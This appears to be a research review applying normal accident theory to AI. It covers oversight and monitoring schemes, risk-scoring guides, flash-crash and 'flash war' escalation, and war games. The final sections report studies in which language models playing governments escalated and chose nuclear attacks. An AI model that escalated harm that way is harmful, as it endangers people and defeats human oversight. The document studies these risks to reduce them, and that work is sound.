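3. **Added safeguards create new failures.** The evidence would be an accident that a monitor, backup or fail-safe helped to cause. A safeguard that simply misses an error does not count, because the error would have done its damage without the safeguard too.
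4. **A human in the loop gives false assurance.** In a clear case, managers allow a system to operate because a person must approve its actions, and that person then approves a harmful one out of habit or without enough information to judge it.
5. **Competitive settings fare worst.** Systems that compete should have more accidents, for the same amount of use, than similar systems whose users all want safety.

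A single well-documented accident can support any of the first four claims, but the fifth needs accident rates from both kinds of setting. If the third premise is right and competitors hide their failures, those rates will be hard to get. Evidence for the second claim is also hard to get, because people can't record near misses they don't notice. Investigators can find these only by going back through the logs after something worse has happened.

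Besides evidence for these claims, an investigator would have to show that several failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen before calling an accident normal in Perrow's sense. The claims can also be true of simpler accidents, since one faulty program can do its damage before anyone reacts, and an inattentive operator can approve a simple mistake.

### Is an opaque part enough?

Maas wrote that emerging AI systems "meet all of the relevant criteria" for normal accidents. One criterion in Perrow's theory is interactive complexity, which concerns how the parts of a system affect one another. But most of Maas's evidence for complexity shows that a single component can be hard to understand.

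Suppose a delivery company uses a neural network to read addresses, and the network misreads one. The parcel goes onto the wrong lorry and arrives in the wrong town. This is a component failure accident because the consequences of the error are easy to follow, even though nobody can explain why the network misread the address.

Suppose two online shops set their prices with simple rules. The first always charges 2 per cent less than the second. The second, relying on its better reputation, always charges 10 per cent more than the first. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they multiply the price by 0.98 × 1.10, or 1.078, each time both shops update, so the price more than doubles in ten rounds. This interaction could surprise both owners even though both rules are easy to understand. If the shops update their prices once a week, the owners have more than two months to notice before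 the price doubles. If they update every second, the owners have about ten seconds. The coupling depends on how the shops use the programs, not on whether the programs learn from data.

A defender of the theory could argue that opacity makes interactions harder to foresee once a neural network is connected to something else. Engineers who can't predict what a network will produce from unfamiliar input can't predict what the next program will receive either. On this view, opacity matters most when the output goes straight to another machine, and much less when an official reads it a week later, which fits the exception for slow court decisions well. It is less convincing to argue that a neural network is itself a system, with millions of connections that interact in ways nobody can follow, because every misread address would then be a normal accident and the term would no longer distinguish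 one kind of AI failure from another.

The third and fourth premises raise a different problem. Deadlines and rivalry may well make accidents more likely, but if a company skips a test to beat a competitor and the untested part fails, that would be bad management by Perrow's later standard. So the more haste or secrecy contributes to an accident, the less it looks like a normal accident. Together, the four premises give good reasons to expect serious AI accidents, but weaker reasons to expect that most of them will be normal ones.

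Maas also argues from general properties instead of examining a set of AI failures one by one. The accidents he names include the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Patriot shootdowns, neither of which involved a system that learned from data. For AI, he cites a published timeline of failures but does not sort its cases by whether several failures interacted. He includes the space shuttle *Challenger* in his list of disasters to which the theory had been useful, but *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that Perrow himself blamed that disaster on serious managerial failures.

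A narrower argument avoids most of these difficulties. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) noted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that normal accidents also happen in systems that people run by hand. They argued that automation adds to the risk because it can take away the time, visibility and opportunity people need to deal with a surprise. This argument depends on how a system is connected and how fast it runs, both of which an investigator can measure. It does not require AI to be complex in some special way.

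### Arms control and human control

Maas's 2019 paper *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* drew three lessons from a comparison of military AI with nuclear weapons. The two encouraging lessons were that established international norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The third was that many military uses of AI will remain susceptible to normal accidents, which makes assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. Diplomats use that phrase for the principle that people should keep a genuine say over the use of force.

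This extends the fourth claim, about false assurance, from a single operator to an international agreement. Under such an agreement, a government could promise to keep a person in charge of every weapon, honour the promise, and still have an accident because that person trusted a wrong classification.

Governments promise too much when they present human control as a guarantee against accidents. But if Scharre was right about the Patriot crews, an agreement that keeps people in control might limit the damage even if it cannot prevent the first mistake.

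### A scoring guide

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) turned the theory into a guide that an organisation could use before anything went wrong. Users first list the AI system's "targets", the things its output can affect. In a chemical plant, the target could be a valve, the flow of liquid through it, or the reaction further along. The choice matters because each target can lead to different consequences.

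For each target, users estimate the worst damage by imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the AI. They also rate the coupling and complexity around it, and look up the result in this table:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

Four further measures indicate whether anyone could step in before an error does harm: the delay before the output takes effect, how well people can observe the system, how often they pay attention to it, and how easily they can correct it. A second table combines the energy in the system with the "knowledge gap", the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. The result indicates how severe the damage might be and whether it could reach bystanders or future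 generations. The guide also rates the AI's autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape confinement, and how human it seems.

The ratings determine which precautions the organisation should take. If the AI acts quickly and people cannot observe it well or rarely look, the organisation should add an oversight component or a monitoring procedure, unless the effects are trivial. If nobody can easily correct the AI or take it offline, the organisation should have a backup that does not use AI. If the table gives a medium rating or higher, the organisation should look for ways to simplify the system and centralise its control.

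One case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users manipulated into producing hate speech. Williams and Yampolskiy noted that Tay posted its replies within seconds. They gave it 1 out of 5 for how well its operators could observe it, and judged that staff were probably watching constantly but could not read every message. They rated the risk of a system accident as catastrophic because interactions on a social network are highly coupled and highly complex. They recommended that a person check every message before Tay posted it, and that Microsoft consult an ethics board.

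Checking each message would have added slack and probably kept most of the hate speech off Twitter. But Tay is a poor example of a normal accident, because people set out to make it misbehave and could exploit one weakness repeatedly. Microsoft had also foreseen some of the danger, since it gave Tay scripted replies for controversial subjects. The failure looks more like misuse of a badly protected product than several faults combining unexpectedly.

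A "catastrophic" rating in the first table describes coupling and complexity, not the amount of harm. The guide separately rated Tay's potential damage to others as low and listed loss of reputation as the worst expected outcome for Microsoft. Tay scored only 2 out of 5 for how easily people could correct it, even though Microsoft could switch it off without practical disruption. By the guide's definition, such a system should score high. Two careful users could easily rate the same system differently, and the paper reports no test of whether they would agree.

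The table does not separate systems very sharply either. Six of its nine cells are medium or higher and therefore call for simplification. Williams and Yampolskiy rated the movement of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as medium, and a dam would get the same rating because its coupling is tight and its interactions are linear. They estimated that a hostile person could do at most about 200 dollars of damage with a Roomba. In a footnote, they added that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. They wrote that this exceeded the harm they had thought possible. An organisation should therefore be cautious about its own estimates for more complicated systems.

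Williams and Yampolskiy recognise that safeguards can backfire. Software that explains a robot's failures in plain language can give a wrong explanation, which they compare to the conflicting pressure gauges that confused operators at Three Mile Island. They argue that an AI that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason. Making AI less opaque is therefore a limited remedy, because an explanation helps only if operators know how far to trust it.

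They also took a first look at real incidents. Of the 92 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, they found some degree of malicious intent in eight, about 9 per cent. They inferred that most AI incidents are accidental, if the collection is representative. But they did not count how many of the other 84 involved several interacting failures, so the figure does not show whether normal accidents are common or rare.

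A system's rating may become outdated as working practices change. Drawing on earlier organisational research, Williams and Yampolskiy's guide describes "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. Parts of the organisation then work together less closely, which causes no trouble until an emergency suddenly requires close coordination. An organisation that rates its system only once, based on its official procedures, could miss this change.

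### Applying the theory and citing it

To apply normal accident theory to AI, an author has to identify which parts interact, judge how much slack is between them, and explain what this implies. Many works that mention Perrow or Maas don't do all three.

Bianchi and colleagues apply normal accident theory to AI in a short essay that adds two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling. One is availability, since almost anyone can obtain an AI model but few people can build a reactor. The other is incompleteness, since developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar data. Both could make accidents more frequent, but neither concerns interactions between parts, so a widely available model that gives wrong answers can cause many component failures without causing a normal accident.

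Bianchi and colleagues disagreed with Maas's description of many AI applications as tightly coupled. They wrote that current models were not, because few systems connected several models together. They marked separate positions for current and future AI on Perrow's chart, and expected the coupling to tighten as companies combined models. They still concluded that a normal accident was only a matter of time, though by their own account that depends on what companies choose to connect.

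Their best example is a proposal to let a language model talk to the driver of a self-driving car. If the model could also operate the brakes and steering, a misunderstanding in conversation could make the car brake or turn. They suggest a screen that asks the driver to confirm before the car acts. This applies Perrow's advice directly by adding slack at the point where one system acts on another. It would also rely on human attention, so it would protect drivers only as long as they read the question before pressing "yes".

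Other parts of the essay are less careful. It presents Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow blamed it on management. It also treats the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as a sign of the complexity Perrow described. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and counting them reveals little about how the model interacts with other systems. Two of the incidents the essay connects to Perrow involved Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. In one, a child asked for a song and got pornography. In the other, children ordered toys without their parents' knowledge. The toy orders show coupling, because Alexa was linked to a credit card, but both incidents can be explained without several hidden failures.

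*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates Maas's argument in a passage on safety engineering. It lists complexity and opacity, the speed of interaction, competing objectives and race dynamics, and concludes that intervening on these "levers" of normal accident risk is important. This is a sensible way to use the theory, since people can act on these factors without knowing whether an accident is inevitable. But the list does not show which factor matters most for a given assistant. Determining that would require the kind of analysis of interactions that the 2018 paper also lacked.

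Some recent works mention Perrow but take their main ideas from other researchers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) credits him with showing that catastrophic failure is built into complex, tightly coupled systems. It bases its own analysis on the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied how NASA came to accept warning signs before the *Challenger* disaster. In her account, people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they come to see the violation as normal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites Perrow for the idea that failure is one of a system's normal behaviours, then turns to Leveson's systems safety, an approach to identifying hazardous states of the whole system and designing controls to prevent or recover from them.

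Other works only cite this literature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on outside checks of AI companies, lists *Normal Accidents* among more than 260 sources. Horowitz (2026) cites the 2019 article on arms control in a footnote, alongside other studies of military AI. The University of Copenhagen's page for that article reports 58 citations in the Scopus database. Citation counts show that researchers know the work, but not that they have tested its claims about accidents.

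Research on AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and can pass work to one another, may come closest to Perrow's original argument. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "Strong Coupling" as a risk, and warns that agents that are too close and too similar may spread errors faster. The phrase resembles Perrow's, but it combines two problems that he treated separately. Agents that work closely together may lack slack, which a pause between them would help with. Similar agents may all make the same mistake, which is a common-mode failure, and using a mixture of models would help with that.

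*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an error can spread when one agent produces a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid and builds on it. The risk is greater when agents communicate in ordinary language instead of a fixed format. The paper cites an experiment by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

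These results support part of the first claim, because errors did pass from one agent to the next. They also show that an additional AI agent may be a weak safeguard. But a bad plan that leads to bad work is an expected and understandable sequence, which makes it a component failure in Perrow's terms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises developers to make each agent more reliable so that fewer errors spread, which fits that reading. Perrow's theory would be needed if each agent made only small, harmless mistakes that combined to cause a serious failure nobody had foreseen.

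## How could military machines start a war that nobody chose?

Scharre feared a "flash war", in which rival automated weapons would react to one another and escalate a fight faster than people could intervene. The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by almost a tenth and recovered within half an hour, largely because trading programs were reacting to one another in a similar way.

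### The flash crash

The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. Their preliminary findings are dated 18 May and their full findings 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

They concluded that one large sale had set off the crash. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader wanted to protect a shareholding by selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The trader was Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, and the contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Selling them all at once would have pushed the price down, so the firm used a program that sold them in small batches. The program set its pace at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of the price or how quickly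 the sale went.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. Investors were already nervous about a debt crisis in Europe, and there were few buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to the trading volume, so the selling program sped up. To use invented numbers, if the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the traders doubled the volume by passing contracts around, it would sell 1,800, although no new buyer had appeared.

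The price of the E-mini fell 3 per cent in four minutes. In one 14-second period, high-frequency programs traded 27,000 contracts. The fall spread to ordinary shares, and FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes a drop of nearly 1,000 points in the Dow Jones index within minutes. More than 20,000 trades went through at absurd prices, as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. A sale of this size normally took hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

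At 2:45:28 p.m., about 13 minutes after the sale began, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then recovered quickly, and the authorities later cancelled many of the absurd trades. Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, but the pause still helped because it interrupted the reactions.

Scharre regards the crash as a normal accident because people could have managed any one of its causes alone. It fits Perrow's theory fairly well, since programs with different owners interacted in a way that surprised everyone and left no time to respond. But the firm made an avoidable mistake by selling $4.1 billion of contracts without a price limit, so by Perrow's later standard it had not tried very hard to be safe. Misuse may also have played a part. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, pleaded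 guilty to manipulating the E-mini market with large orders that he cancelled before anyone could accept them. He did this on the day of the crash but continued for five years afterwards, so his orders alone do not explain it.

### From the market to the battlefield

Scharre was not the first to compare markets with war. In The New Atlantis (2015), a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, recalled drawing the comparison at a discussion that Scharre had hosted. He wrote that critics had been making the point for years but credited Scharre with pressing it on colleagues who were less inclined to worry. Scharre (2016) was using the phrase "flash war" by January of that year, and he set out the argument at an event in Geneva that April. The event's agenda, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016),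 criticized most discussion of risk for dealing with weapons that worked as intended. Scharre gave the argument a full section in his book *Army of None* (2018).

The argument is that competition over speed gives both sides a reason to let machines decide, since a side that waits for human approval may lose to weapons that react in a fraction of a second. Armies also keep their software secret, so neither side knows how the other's weapons will respond to a particular move. As Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018), nobody can suspend a battle the way regulators can suspend trading in a share whose price moves too fast.

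A military cannot tell from its own weapons' settings whether a mistaken exchange of fire will die out or escalate, because that also depends on settings its opponent keeps secret. If side A's weapons fire 1.5 shots for every shot they receive and side B's fire 1.2, each full round of replies multiplies the shooting by 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8, and one mistaken shot grows to about 357 by the tenth round. If B's weapons instead fire only 0.5 shots for every shot they receive, the multiplier is 0.75 and the exchange dies out, even though A's software is the same.

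As with the two online shops that kept raising each other's prices, people can step in only if the machines respond to each other slowly enough. Real weapons would also run out of ammunition, one of the limits in Scharre's measure of damage potential.

### Two enemies in one system

Most of Perrow's examples had a single owner. A company runs a reactor, engineers have designed the whole of it, and its operators can rehearse emergencies. In a flash war, the interacting parts belong to enemies, and no one has designed the combined system. An inspector who examined each side's weapons separately might find nothing wrong with either.

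Testing cannot reliably show a state how its weapons will interact with an enemy's, because the state has to guess how the enemy's software behaves, and the enemy has good reason to make that guess wrong. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* goes further and claims that nobody could ever train for, test or truly foresee a fast exchange between two adversaries' swarms.

The argument also stretches Perrow's definition. He described several failures combining, but in a flash war every weapon might do exactly what its owner intended. By contrast, the financial firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a fault in its own software. Its new trading program kept repeating orders that it had already completed, and the firm, which suffered most of the damage, had no quick way to switch it off. Better testing could have prevented that loss, but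 it might not prevent a fight between two weapons that had each passed every test.

Perrow thought his theory suited a single hard-wired system better than loosely connected ones. Applying it to a flash war assumes that two hostile forces can become as tightly coupled as the parts of a reactor. That is plausible while both are within range and firing without human approval, but it stops being true when either side can withdraw or wait. The theory therefore predicts a flash war only for particular deployments.

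### Swarms at close range

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes two countries in a severe crisis that have placed swarms of armed drones close together. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, since it may be destroyed if it waits. A simple malfunction, a sudden movement or sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could then start the shooting.

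They contrasted this with the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War. Missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so officers could check a warning before anyone responded to it. Autonomous weapons would remove that time on purpose, because doing so makes them militarily useful.

Altmann and Sauer argued that this danger was more than theoretical, since algorithms already ran out of control in civilian life. Besides the flash crash, they cited a real case much like that of the two shops. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed. These cases show that simple programs can escalate without anyone intending it, but not that armed forces would let weapons interact as freely as sellers let their pricing programs.

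Altmann and Sauer also expected autonomous weapons to make deliberate attacks more tempting. Drones put no pilots at risk, they can be cheap, and a swarm can overwhelm a defence by attacking from many directions. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones. If swarms seemed able to threaten nuclear missiles or command posts, governments would grow more nervous even if no attacker expected to succeed. False alarms would then be more dangerous, because officers would be more likely to believe them. But Altmann and Sauer limited the argument about escalation to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons.

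### The Cuban missile crisis with autonomous ships

The political scientist Michael Horowitz approached the problem through deterrence, the use of threats to prevent an attack. In a talk summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on how autonomous weapons may act faster and may leave people with less control over what happens in battle. In his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, he imagined the Cuban missile crisis with autonomous ships.

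In October 1962 the US Navy formed a line around Cuba to stop Soviet ships from delivering weapons. Suppose its warships had been uncrewed and programmed to fire at any vessel that crossed the line. The threat would have been harder to dismiss as a bluff, because there would have been no captains to hesitate and the president could not have recalled the ships if they were out of contact. But the ships would also have fired on a freighter whose captain had not yet received an order to turn round, even if both governments wanted to avoid a war.

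The threat would have worked only if the Soviet government believed the ships were autonomous. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from the outside, because the difference may be one software setting. The United States could therefore have accepted the danger of ships it could not recall and still not have made its threat more convincing.

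Human delay mattered in the real crisis too. American forces dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine, and its officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, debated a nuclear attack before deciding against it. An autonomous submarine would have needed a rule written in advance by someone who had foreseen that situation.

NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's view that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. Commanders therefore have reason to want fast weapons but also to be careful with them.

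### How far the comparison with markets holds

A trade takes microseconds, but a weapon needs time to reach its target, however quickly the decision to launch it is made. A drone flying at 30 metres a second needs almost 17 minutes to cover 30 kilometres, but only ten seconds to cover 300 metres. An enemy might use 17 minutes to check a warning or contact the other government, but ten seconds would be too short for either. Distance therefore provides slack, which armed forces lose when they place weapons close together.

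Commanders also have different incentives from high-frequency traders. Traders make money by leaving decisions to programs and expect to do so thousands of times a day, while commanders rarely fight and can lose a war through one mistake. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that leaders try to avoid limiting their own options when a conflict could escalate, and that they care most about control over the most destructive weapons. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then headed the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber because "I like the man in the loop". Russia may be an exception, since it has described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, although experts disagree about whether the weapon exists and how close it is to service.

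States can also hold their forces back. Withdrawing ships weakens the coupling because fewer remain within range. This differs from a falling market, where traders who leave reduce the number of buyers and may push prices down further. A government that fears an accident can withdraw its forces without the enemy's agreement, though it may have to give up territory or look weak.

These differences make it unlikely that machines alone could turn a small clash into a major war, but they are less reassuring about how people would respond to the clash. Horowitz warns that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war quickly may adopt riskier nuclear policies, such as planning to launch as soon as they receive a warning or giving local commanders advance authority to fire. Time pressure also makes people rely on quick intuition instead of careful thought. A one-minute fight between machines that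 destroyed only drones could therefore still lead a frightened government to order an attack it would not have chosen the day before.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this. Countries with nuclear weapons already plan for sudden defeats in conventional war, and software that detects a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. He expects the danger to depend largely on how confident a country is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that fears losing its whole arsenal has more reason to automate its response than one that can wait because it is sure its submarines would survive.

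He also thinks the danger will change as people get used to the technology. They tend to expect too much of a new system and stop looking for its errors. Later they may trust it less than it deserves, until experience teaches them how well it works. Commanders' fear of losing control is therefore a weaker safeguard in the early years, when they may overestimate their control. Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. Both the case for flash war and most of the objections to it rest on reasoning and on examples from elsewhere.

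### Cyberattacks and missile defence

Distance offers almost no protection against cyberattacks. *Army of None* discusses automated "hacking back", in which software responds to an intrusion by attacking its apparent source. If two countries used such software, their systems could exchange attacks within milliseconds and start what Scharre calls a "flash cyberwar".

A counterattack might also draw in a country that had nothing to do with the attack. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over without the owners' knowledge, so the response may hit a hospital or a company in a third country. In the flash crash, the fall in one market similarly spread to others that had no part in the original sale.

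In 2016 seven programs competed against one another in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They searched one another's software for weaknesses and repaired their own without human help. But the contest took place on a closed network under rules set by the organisers, and a real conflict would have no referee to enforce such rules. When Scharre wrote his book, no case of fully automated hacking back was publicly known, though he noted that secrecy makes it hard to be sure.

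American officials disagreed about how much to delegate to machines. One told Scharre that he would accept autonomy only for defending networks. Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, was willing to let a machine decide on a counterattack. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons did not settle the question, because it exempted cyberweapons. Scharre, who helped write the policy, explained that including them would probably have prevented agreement on any policy.

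Missile defence also happens too fast for careful human judgement, and armed forces have for years let some systems fire on their own. When Work compared it with cyber defence, he reasoned that in both cases everyone "coming at you" is an enemy. The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq show that this assumption can be wrong. Even so, missile defence is less likely to cause a chain of retaliation. An interceptor can reach only what is in the air nearby, and if its target really is an enemy missile, the enemy has already attacked. The greater danger is that it hits a friendly or neutral aircraft. Automated cyber counterattack is much more like the flash crash, because each side's response can give the other a reason to attack.

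### An arms race or poor testing?

Altmann and Sauer expected countries to race to build autonomous weapons, partly because software is easy to copy or steal. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers had warned in an open letter that such a race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pressed ahead. Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race, but he still thought military competition could speed up war and weaken human control. He added that believing in a race could itself lead countries to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

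The distinction affects what governments should do. If the problem is a race, a country that slows down alone may fall behind, so it needs an agreement with its rivals. But each country has a reason to fix poor testing whatever its rivals do, because its own troops will have to work beside the weapons. Careful testing would also prevent some false alarms and malfunctions that could start a flash war, though it would do much less about how two well-tested systems interact.

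There is recent evidence that political leaders think the way Scharre feared. Lawfare quotes an order from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to put AI into a variety of military systems. Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and judged moving too slowly to be riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. He was therefore prepared to accept less safety for more speed, though the order does not show that any particular weapon went into service without proper tests.

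### What states could do, and what they have agreed

Altmann and Sauer wanted a binding treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Nineteen governments had called for a ban by 2017. Altmann and Sauer dismissed a code of conduct because it would do nothing for stability. They also doubted that major powers would agree merely to keep swarms apart or to put nuclear weapons off limits to swarms, because those powers would lose military advantages.

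Verification is the main difficulty with a ban on autonomous weapons. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous, and an army could reinstall the banned software minutes after they left. To address this, Altmann and Sauer proposed sealed recorders that would store the commands passing between each weapon and its operators. A state accused of cheating would give the encrypted records to an international body. The records could help establish who had broken the treaty, but only after the fighting.

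Scharre preferred negotiated "rules of the road" and "firebreaks" that would limit how far an accident could spread. His critic in The New Atlantis objected that such talks might legalise the weapons, but accepted that the talks would be better than nothing if states deployed the weapons anyway.

As one safeguard, each state could copy the five-second pause in Chicago by programming its weapons to stop after a few shots until a person approved more. In the earlier arithmetic, this reduces one side's replies to zero, which ends the exchange whatever the other side's software does. A state could do this without a referee or any knowledge of the enemy's rules. But if the attack was real, a force that stops firing may take further losses, so states are most likely to accept the pause where they could survive those losses.

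Governments have made their strongest commitments on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use them. Horowitz lists France, Britain and China as having also ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. These promises cover the last step of an escalation, but a clash between conventional weapons could still lead a person to take that step.

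Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States published in 2023. Horowitz regards it as the start of shared norms. It may encourage governments to handle their own systems more carefully, but it does not help them predict how a rival's weapons will react. He also suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. It would address the secrecy that makes interactions hard to predict by giving countries a forum for sharing information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy.

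On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. No one could use it during an exchange of fire that lasts seconds. It could help in the hours afterwards, when each government has to decide whether the other meant to attack, provided the weapons have stopped firing by then.

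## What do war games and real operations show about flash war?

Researchers have used war games to study flash war, in which machines would escalate without anyone choosing to, because nobody can stage a real clash between two automated forces to see whether it spreads. Most of these games test what players choose to do, whether the players are people or computer programs. Reckless choices in such a game don't show that fast machines can start a war by themselves.

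### A war game in East Asia

The war game closest to the flash-war argument comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the game, in which human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems in a conflict between China and the United States and its allies. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has published an account of the moves.

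China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fire without human approval, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the blockade, which failed.

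China turned to submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets, the fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The United States said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

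RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". The players' moves only partly support this conclusion. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributes the escalation to the AI's puzzling behaviour and to how easy it felt to attack uncrewed machines. It describes no exchange of fire between machines that was too fast for people to stop, and the allies sank the submarine deliberately. Because people played the game, machine speed could affect it only through the rules and through someone's judgement of what fast machines would do.

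The game is more informative about mixing people and machines. According to the foundation, RAND thought escalation was less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can step in and losing a drone gives less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. The most dangerous arrangement is the reverse, where machines make the decisions and people do most of the fighting. In the game, the allies were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the dangerous one. The conflict still escalated, and China decided when. Keeping people in control on one side did not prevent a war, partly because those people chose to retaliate.

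Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. But one game can show only that a sequence of events is possible, and different players might have produced a different sequence. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes RAND's other experiments from that year, which tested how well autonomous combat vehicles fought, not whether they escalated.

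### Language models as governments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues replaced the human players in a war game with language models. In each simulation, one model ran all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations, for 150 simulations in all: no conflict, the aftermath of an invasion and the aftermath of a cyberattack.

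The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, so one nuclear attack counted as much as 15 acts of military posturing. All five models escalated at first, and some runs' scores jumped by more than half in a single turn. In the neutral situation, the average score for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of its actions. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training in safety and following instructions, chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time. One of its explanations read, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks in any situation.

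Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They had given some countries conflicting goals, and they warned that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results. Developers have since replaced all five models. Still, the large gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that training can change how readily a model escalates, which matters to anyone who plans to take advice from one.

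### Payne's nuclear crises

Newer models were no more peaceful in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

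At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 per cent figure to threats, but the paper reports it for actual use. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

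Under the game's rules, the side that took the more extreme action each turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that held back while its opponent escalated was therefore likely to lose territory. Real crises sometimes work like this, but a government that escalates can also lose allies, money or public support.

GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against the other models but won 75 per cent of its games with one, using nuclear weapons in all of them. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time the model had to reason on each turn. The result suggests that GPT-5.2 took greater risks when it faced a final defeat, which is different from a machine acting too fast for anyone to intervene. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios that contained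 them.

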